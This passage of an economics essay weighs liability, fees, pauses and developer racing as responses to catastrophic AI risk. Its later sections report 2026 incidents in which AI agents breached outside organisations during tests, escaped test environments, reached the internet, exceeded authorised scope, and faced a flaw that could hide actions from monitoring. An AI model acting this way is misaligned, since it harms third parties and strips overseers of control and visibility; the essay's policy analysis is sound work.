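That result depends on a fee that varies with what each developer does. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of it. A fee based on those answers alone would repeat the mistake of charging nuclear plants by the megawatt. He also mentions individualised fees, but to set them the experts would need to know which precautions each developer had taken, and developers keep much of that secret.

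Trout proposes the survey because he expects officials to know less than the companies, so he does not assume an all-knowing agency. He also says the method needs more testing. He takes more for granted about the officials' motives. Officials would choose the experts, write the questions, put a value on each disaster and decide which models count, and a developer facing a $10 billion fee would lobby them at every step.

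The scheme could still do some good despite these problems. If lobbying halved the fees, the precaution would save the developer only $2.5 billion, and the developer would no longer take it. But releasing the model would still incur a $5 billion fee, so a developer that stood to gain $4 billion would not release it, though it would under liability alone. Fees that were too high would also do harm. If they doubled, the developer would face a bill of $13 billion even with the precaution, and would abandon a model worth $12 billion that costs society $8 billion. Choosing between this scheme and the present arrangement requires judging how much too high or too low a real agency's fees would be.

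Trout would spend the money from the fee on public purposes such as safety research, rather than hold it in reserve for victims. A matching formula would favour projects that several developers support. Four developers giving $1 million each would attract another $12 million, while one developer giving $4 million would attract nothing. Taxpayers would pay after a disaster. No payment would follow extinction, so for that risk the fee would be only a tax.

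### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed that AI developers should pay the people they put at risk instead of paying an insurer. An ordinary insurer would sell a developer cheap cover against killing everyone, since nobody would be left to claim. Soares concludes that "apocalypse insurance" has to pay out in advance. A developer would pay each person now for permission to risk that person's life, and would have to stop if it could not afford to. He argues that consistent believers in free markets should want this, because risking other people's lives without paying them is a kind of theft.

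One commenter tried to price the risk that AI wipes out humanity before 2100. He took a forecast of 0.38% for that risk, valued the world at twenty years of its output, and divided the expected loss into 77 equal yearly payments. World output was then about $100 trillion a year, so the world would be worth $2,000 trillion, and 0.38% of that is $7.6 trillion. Each payment comes to about $99 billion, which agrees with his figure of about $100 billion a year. Among 8 billion people, that would be roughly $12 per person a year.

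The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are very uncertain. At a 10% risk, which many people in the field would consider moderate, the bill would be $2.6 trillion a year. The commenter also pointed out that the original estimate left out the value of human life. At $10 million a life, 8 billion people would be worth forty times the estimate's figure for the world, and even a 0.38% risk would cost nearly $4 trillion a year. A developer could afford the original bill with help from investors, but no company could afford the other two.

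Someone therefore has to set the price. Soares suggests large prediction markets, where people bet real money on what will happen, but a trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect. Voluntary bargaining would fail, as it can with Arrow's landowners, because anyone could hold out and some people would refuse any sum. A body that set one price and overrode refusals would have much the same powers as a government, and developers would have the same reasons to lobby it. Soares does not expect anyone to build such a scheme. As a last resort, he calls for states to jointly shut down advanced AI development, though he says he does not expect that to work either.

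## Harms that cannot be undone

People often defend markets because they find and correct errors. A company that sells a bad product loses customers, its rivals learn what to avoid, and nobody has to know in advance which product is best. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience, the ability to learn and recover from mistakes, was usually the better strategy. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his argument in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes a free society as one that lets large numbers of people make small experiments. Some of them "come to grief", but society learns where the hazards are. On this view, centralised safety management blocks that learning.

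A market can learn from a failure only if people survive it. Trying many methods helps a market discover small errors, but it also makes a fatal error more likely. Suppose 100 companies each try a different method, and each method has an independent 1% chance of failing badly. If a failure ruins only the company that chose the method, about one company fails and the others learn to avoid its mistake. If any failure would kill everyone, there is a 63% chance that everyone dies.

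A defender of markets can answer that AI systems will probably cause minor accidents before they can cause a catastrophe, and that companies will learn from the accidents. That hope is reasonable if the warnings come and people act on them, but the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives a discouraging example. Policymakers had seen SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity for a pandemic. This damages confidence in governments at least as much as in markets.

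Liability also requires survivors who can sue. A fatal car crash cannot be undone, but the victim's family can sue, and that threat encourages carmakers to take care. Extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim, so the threat of damages cannot deter it. Leigh adds that future people, who would lose the most, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. This is why Weil and Soares look for ways to make developers pay before a disaster happens.

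### The option value of waiting

When a mistake cannot be corrected, it may be worth learning more before acting. Kenneth Arrow, whose article on invention Demsetz attacked, helped to work out when this is true. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that could not be restored once developed, and showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will be too willing to develop it now. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

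Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, releasing it causes a loss of 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait one period, learn whether the system is safe, and release it only if it is | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now, if someone could stop the harm after a loss of 10 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 | 17 |
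| Wait one period, learn nothing, and release | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |

Waiting forgoes 9 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is slightly better than releasing the system now. If someone could stop the harm early, an immediate release would be much better. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 0 at best, because the developer would then do better never to release the system. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only when the developer learns something from the delay.

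Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of learning with the advantage of waiting. In the example, waiting with the prospect of learning is worth 9 more than waiting without it, and this difference is the quasi-option value. But waiting with the prospect of learning is worth only 1 more than releasing the system now. If the system had a 5% chance of being unsafe, releasing it now would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.5, even though the harm would be just as permanent. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point when they wrote that irreversibility alone does not rule out an action.

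The source of the knowledge also matters. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, so a delay gives them time to learn. An oil company may have to drill before it knows whether an offshore field contains enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critics that the case for some development becomes stronger when only development can provide the information. They add that whether this is so is a factual question, and that for most such decisions research can provide the information without development.

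AI resembles both examples, because researchers can study existing models without building a more dangerous one, but they may learn more from the dangerous one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety once researchers can examine the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment. This plan depends on whether the developer can contain the system while testing it. If the system could escape from the laboratory, building it might already be the irreversible step.

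Bostrom also models how tests could inform the decision of when to launch. The system begins with one of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and researchers run another test each time it falls by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with an 80% risk usually fails, but a test cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

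An advocate of a government pause therefore has to show that officials would use the time well. In the two-period example, suppose a pause either reveals whether the system is safe or reveals nothing, and nobody releases the system if the pause reveals nothing. The pause is then better than an immediate release only if the chance of learning is above 8 in 9. If an unsafe system would cause a loss of 150 instead of 100, releasing it now would be worth only 3, and the chance of learning would only have to be above 1 in 3. A government does not have to be very competent to justify a delay when the alternative is bad enough. But an advocate still has to explain what researchers would investigate during the pause, who would judge the results and which results would end it.

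### State action that cannot be undone

Critics of state control can apply the same reasoning to the government's mistakes. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy can also impose unrecoverable costs, such as the price of scrubbers that a power station has to install, and this is a reason to wait until the danger is clearer.

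In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from pollution changes unpredictably, and society can make one irreversible commitment to end emissions. If the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year, his formula implies that society should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the policy. The economist Charles Sims adds political inflexibility to the policy's sunk costs, and notes that together they often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. These results do not transfer easily to an AI catastrophe, because society in Pindyck's model can watch the harm grow and then act, and a sudden catastrophe might not allow that.

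Some of the losses that critics of AI regulation fear are much worse than wasted money. Bostrom lists several ways in which a pause could do lasting damage:

- Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, which could move the world in a more totalitarian direction.
- An exemption for national security could shift AI work from civilians to the military, and increase the risk of a coup or an extreme concentration of power.
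- A pause that began as a brief measure could harden into a permanent ban, and humanity would lose the benefits of the technology for good.

Bostrom compares the last danger to a swimmer who means to go in but shrinks from the cold water. When the date for launching AI arrives, the people in charge may decide "not today", and do so again on each new date. Even if no one procrastinates, each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to wait, since most of them will be neither very old nor very sick. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite delay. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad power over the timing. A strictly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, while under a less strict one it might continue only in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

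A commenter under Tabarrok's essay reported a similar argument about surveillance. The Soviet Union, which collapsed with the technology of the 1970s, might have survived with the technology of 2020. If a state could use AI to monitor everyone's phone, organised protest might become impossible, and a democracy that failed might never recover. The commenter knew of no detailed version of the argument but thought the question important. Another commenter, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, supported a pause partly because AGI itself could make totalitarianism more likely. Critics therefore have to compare the danger of tyranny with and without a pause.

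The obvious reply is that legislators can repeal laws. Leigh gives a bad policy that can be repealed as an example of a recoverable mistake, although he is discussing economic policy in general, not a ban on AI. The reply is convincing for most proposed rules. A legislature that requires companies to test their models this year can drop the requirement next year, but it could not reverse human extinction.

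Repeal still requires politicians who want it and voters who can replace them if they don't. Tabarrok complains that America's 1970s environmental review law now obstructs solar and wind farms, although Congress could have repealed it at any time. The expiry date Broughel recommends would help, because a pause would continue only if legislators voted to renew it. An expiry date would be less useful against a surveillance system whose operators could influence the vote.

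Even a small chance of permanent failure can matter a lot. In the two-period example, a pause with more than a 1 in 9 chance of becoming permanent is worse than an immediate release. If the pause instead had a 1% chance of leading to a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it would be worth 7.9, slightly less than the 8 from releasing the system now. But if the catastrophe and the tyranny would each cause a loss of 150, the pause would be worth 7.4 and an immediate release only 3. An advocate of mandatory tests can probably keep the risk of tyranny very low, but someone who wants a worldwide ban, with inspectors powerful enough to enforce it, has to take that risk much more seriously.

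### What a delay costs the living

A delay also causes harm that no later vote can undo, because people die while they wait. Matthew Barnett used the yearly death rate to set the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year pause, about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom gives a similar death rate of 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year.

Barnett's threshold rests on the assumptions that AGI would end these deaths if it went well and that a one-year pause would postpone this by a full year. It also counts every death as equally bad and gives no weight to people who do not exist yet. The timing assumption holds even if new treatments would take ten years to reach patients, because a pause would still delay them by a year.

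The threshold falls if AGI is likely to go badly, because some of the people who die during the pause would have been killed by AGI anyway. If AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the pause needs to reduce that chance by only about 0.35 percentage points. The threshold also falls if AGI extends lives by decades instead of centuries. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and AGI would give everyone another 20. During a one-year pause, 0.7% of people would die and lose those 20 extra years, while extinction would make everyone lose 60. The pause would then be justified even if it reduced the chance of extinction by slightly less than a quarter of a percentage point.

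The length of the pause also matters. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If the first year cut the risk by ten percentage points, the other nine would cut it by another ten, which is more than the roughly 6% of people who would die in that time. If the first year cut the risk by only five points, the other nine would save fewer lives than would be lost in that time. By Barnett's measure, a short pause could therefore be justified even if a long one was not.

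Bostrom's simplest model leads to a much more striking number. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

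(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If people could expect to live only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33%. But both figures compare launching immediately with never launching, so they give no reason to reject a pause of a few years.

Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which safety work gradually lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk falls. People maximise their expected years of life by waiting until the risk has fallen to:

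p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people in his model should accept an AI launch once the chance of extinction falls to 19%.

That death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Most people who die are old, so only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, as Bostrom's own count of daily deaths implies. Using 0.76% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 10%, the original formula favours launching immediately, but the corrected one favours waiting between four and five years. Bostrom's later models also account for better lives after AGI, a preference for earlier benefits and an aversion to risking one's life. He finds that most of the best delays are still modest, but he keeps the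 original starting death rate.

Other objections to the calculation are moral. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then pass the test if the remaining 4% gained 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would reject such a launch, so an increase in average life expectancy cannot be enough to justify one.

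A commenter objected to Barnett that the developers of AGI would be risking the lives of people who had not consented. Barnett replied that anyone who forcibly stopped AGI would also be making a choice for others, who would die of old age without having consented to that. The commenter thought the two choices were different because someone who creates a danger for everybody is an aggressor and someone who prevents it is not. More accurate mortality figures would not settle this disagreement.

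Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But their preference also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and he fears the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

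The largest omission is the people who might live later. If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of that future, and a reduction in risk of 0.0001 percentage points would justify it. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that the best timeline also depends on factors his paper leaves out. Barnett replies that morality may be partial, and that he does not feel a strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the species survives. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. Someone who gives those lives even a little weight will accept a longer delay than Barnett's threshold allows, provided that the delay lowers the risk.

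## Competition between developers and the limits of self-restraint

A developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers and investors to faster rivals. It bears that loss alone, while most of the benefit goes to the public and to the rivals, who would also suffer in a catastrophe. Developers' limited assets make this problem worse, but it would exist even if every developer could pay for all the harm it caused.

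Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they work at the same pace, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it wins $80 billion. A carefully built model causes $5 billion in expected harm and a rushed one causes $15 billion, and each developer pays in full for the harm its own model causes. The table shows what each would earn, in billions of dollars.

| | B takes care | B races |
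|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 15, B earns 65 |
| **A races** | A earns 65, B earns 15 | A earns 35, B earns 35 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 billion more by racing, because it gains $30 billion of business at B's expense and pays only $10 billion more in damages. B reasons the same way, so both race and earn $35 billion each, although each would have earned $45 billion if both had taken care. The expected harm rises from $10 billion to $30 billion. The example leaves out what customers gain from having the models sooner. If that gain exceeded $20 billion, the race would benefit society despite the companies' losses.

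Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a similar table, which it attributes to people who think their side should race. It argues that they may overestimate the gains from racing, and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer can seldom count on the $65 billion, because its rival will not stay careful for long.

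### When rivals would rather stop

The dilemma can disappear if a disaster would ruin both companies, whoever caused it. Suppose careful development carries no risk, but there is a 20% chance of disaster if either company races. A company that races alone expects 80% of $80 billion, or $64 billion, which is more than the $50 billion it would earn if both took care. If the chance of disaster is 50%, a company that races alone expects $40 billion, so each company prefers to take care as long as the other does. But if one races, the other does better to race as well, since it expects $25 billion from racing and $10 billion from taking care.

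*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses the same distinction in a model of two companies that can watch each other's progress. When the danger is small compared with the profits, each keeps going whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. In January 2026, two company heads described their position as the second case. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

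In this model, if companies can see immediately when a rival stops, they do not race forever once the danger is large enough. If they find out too slowly, they can keep racing indefinitely. If each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

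A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is high enough, the leading company holds back until safety research or its rival catches up, and racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium. The companies do this only to protect their profits, without government pressure. The model gives good theoretical support for market handling, but restraint becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do.

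Both models also assume that the companies know how great the danger is. Suppose one company in the example above believes the chance of disaster is 50% and the other believes it is 20%. The second will race, so the first will too, even if its higher estimate is correct.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the timing of deployment. Because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, the loss appears in all their calculations and cancels out, so even an enormous catastrophe does not deter them. This disagreement depends on what a company thinks its own restraint would achieve. The size of the disaster gives the company no reason to wait if a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but the danger gives both of them a reason to wait if the rival would respond to the company's restraint by stopping too.

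### Trout's case against competition

Trout ranks some distortions at least as high as limited assets, and he discusses the fight for market share first. When he wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they expected a very large market. Many developers were startups running at a loss. A startup that misses its growth targets can lose its investors and have to close or sell itself, and Trout thinks this worries many managers more than the remote chance of a ruinous lawsuit.

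Competition also affects which safety research companies do. They have spent heavily on refining methods for training chatbots with human ratings, which make the product better as well as safer. But some experts think more capable systems will need entirely new methods, perhaps with safety guarantees that can be checked mathematically. Trout suspects that developers do too little of this exploratory research because it costs a lot before it produces anything and rivals can copy the results. He considers public grants essential for it.

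Trout uses nuclear power as an example of a shared reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", since one careless operator could turn the public against them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, spreads good practice and reports on each operator's performance. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

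This example helps defenders of the market, but the institute had help from a federal regulator that could revoke licences. It once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to that regulator. The owners founded the institute only after an accident. Since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of a major disaster at any plant, but this had not led them to police each other. Frontier developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute.

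Good intentions would not remove the problem. Suppose every developer cares only about humanity's welfare and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases the system is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce it by sharing their evidence and agreeing not to act alone, but competitors have commercial reasons to keep evidence to themselves.

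### The Harris School model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing companies and their resources affect existential risk. In the paper's model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, which the companies believe would be enormously valuable. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

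If the industry's resources are fixed, dividing them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom. Each company expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of companies passes a critical level, after which the expected value is negative but the companies keep racing.

UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Suppose other companies will build AGI anyway, with a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every company 100. A company that stays out expects to lose 20. Entering raises the chance of disaster to 21% but gives the company a one in ten chance of winning a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster, so its expected loss falls to about 13. The company therefore enters, even though it would have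 preferred that nobody build AGI. Its leader could sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the industry has fewer companies than the critical number, because developers spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if the industry has more. A government that limited computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few competitors and reduce it in a crowded one. To choose well, officials would have to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number, which depends on payoffs that nobody can observe directly. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, a policy that established companies would presumably welcome.

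### How much one developer's restraint achieves

UChicago Harris also reports that if one company could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down in response. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much difference this would make. He considers three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable.

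Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts the delay only if:

V ≥ N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the right side is about 8.3%. Under a rule that set the same pace for every lab, the delay would be worth accepting if V was at least r, or 0.25%, because the labs would count all the hazard instead of a third of it each, and none would lose ground to a rival.

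In Gan's baseline case, the racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction of 18 percentage points is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it would still be very large.

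These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the labs race at the speed he assumes. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule is also drastic, leaving only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe in the baseline case would fall only to 47%.

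Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and the cost of enforcement, so its common rule is an ideal institution. Demsetz would object to comparing that ideal with a real race and then putting a government in charge. But the comparison identifies what a real rule would have to change. Gan finds that if every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. The voluntary accord on safety controls that six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not limit speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

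### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 looks like the behaviour these models predict. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable defence of the change is that a careful developer that stops may only hand the lead to a careless one. But anyone who saw the original pledge as a form of market discipline was relying on a promise that the company could withdraw when keeping it became a competitive disadvantage.

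Several months later, both leading startups admitted that their systems had entered other organisations' computers during tests. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected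 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The incidents show that developers took too little care with these tests and that outsiders bore some of the consequences, but not that competition was the cause. A government laboratory with no rivals could also configure a test badly, so blaming competition requires evidence that the companies skipped precautions to save time or money.

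Defenders of the market can point to later cases in which developers paused training or withheld a model. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

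These decisions probably cost the companies money, and they contradict any claim that competition makes restraint impossible. During its September pause, OpenAI also set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet, and the company then closed them off. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October.

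### Why they paused

Liability could explain some of this restraint. A break-in has an identifiable victim who can sue, and the damages would be small enough for OpenAI or Anthropic to pay. Commercial pressure could also explain some of it, since few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. If these were the main reasons, the market handled accidents of this size as its defenders expect. But both reasons would be much weaker for a catastrophe that no company could pay for and no customer had foreseen.

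The companies may also have wanted to protect their reputations or to act before legislators did. Trout cites an argument that the nuclear industry's self-regulation depends on a constant threat of stricter rules. If AI companies paused because they feared new laws, some of the credit belongs to the governments that might have passed them. In that case, an advocate of leaving AI to the market cannot count on the same restraint without that threat.

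Conviction is also a plausible motive, because the heads of both companies have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. But outsiders cannot observe motives, and any of these would lead a company to pause after an embarrassing incident. A long and expensive halt over a danger that had not yet caused any incident would be better evidence of conviction. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since the company acted on its own tests before releasing the model, though it was already under scrutiny for what its agents had done.

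OpenAI's rivals did not visibly stop when it did. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). A company can release a finished model while slowing the training of the next one, so these launches do not prove that the rivals kept up their pace. But OpenAI could not have told from the launches whether anyone had followed its example, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is hard to sustain because of this uncertainty.

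### Why companies ask for common rules

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea of slowing down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development.

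The payoff table suggests an innocent explanation for the companies' support. Both developers would earn more if both took care, but each loses by going first, so each has a reason to want a rule that binds the other. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that companies need not be public-spirited to call for industry-wide rules, because common limits reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety. On this view, the companies' request is evidence that self-restraint has limits, since they are best placed to know.

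Critics of the proposal have a less flattering explanation, warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Both explanations could be true, since a rule could make AI safer while also keeping out newcomers. Gan's common rule, for example, maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Economists would be suspicious of competitors in an ordinary industry who agreed to slow down together.

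Not everyone in the industry wants such an agreement. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can decide for themselves when to wait, though a company that is behind may also oppose a slowdown because it wants to catch up.

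The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' speeches. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict the companies asking for it. An expensive mandatory licence for every developer would be a minor cost to OpenAI but could put a startup out of business. The evaluators could also help with the problem of trust if they were free to tell rivals and the public whether a company that claimed to have stopped had done so.

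## How governments fail, and what they have done about AI

A rule that binds every developer needs a government to enforce it, and governments can fail in two ways that matter here. Ordinary failure makes a policy cost more or achieve less than it should, through delay, badly designed rules or favours to organised groups. Risk-raising failure makes a catastrophe more likely. It happens when states race each other to build AI weapons, when a government misuses AI against its own citizens or other countries, or when a strict rule moves the work to less careful developers.

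Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, an expected saving of $5 billion. If delay and paperwork cost $3 billion, the rule is still worth having. If it also drives work to a careless developer and so adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk, the added expected loss is $6 billion, and the rule does more harm than good even without the delay and paperwork. For a $10 trillion disaster, the $3 billion would hardly matter, but the expected loss from the added risk would be ten times as large.

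### Ordinary failure

Politicians tend to undervalue benefits that arrive after the next election. Officials usually know less about a model than the company that built it. Agencies tend to expand their mandates beyond the problem they were set up to solve.

A paper from the Cato Institute on American state and local AI laws adds that governments often lack technical staff, and that the technology may change before a rule takes effect. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and governors signed fewer than 100. Many of the new laws commissioned studies or punished the makers of fake pornography, so they reveal little about how states would handle a catastrophic risk.

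The paper's main concern is opportunity cost, meaning the products and discoveries that a rule prevents. It cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10% within a few years. With world output at about $100 trillion, delaying a 2% gain by one year would cost about $2 trillion. But only a rule that stopped the use of AI almost everywhere would cost that much. Requiring a few frontier developers to test their newest models would delay a small part of the gain.

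### Nuclear power

Tabarrok's main historical example is nuclear technology. He argues that governments regulated it strictly and held back the civilian industry, but still raced to build weapons that could end civilisation. The costs of American reactors fit his claim about the civilian industry. According to *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026), they fell by about 14% a year from 1954 to 1968 and then rose by roughly 23% a year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they continued to rise, by 5 to 10% a year.

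The government's share of the blame is less clear. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when builders repeated a standard design. To find out why, they studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to interruptions by safety officials and inspectors. A new design with much thicker steel also added a lot, as did poor management. In one survey, workers got nothing done in 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools and materials or because crews got in each other's way.

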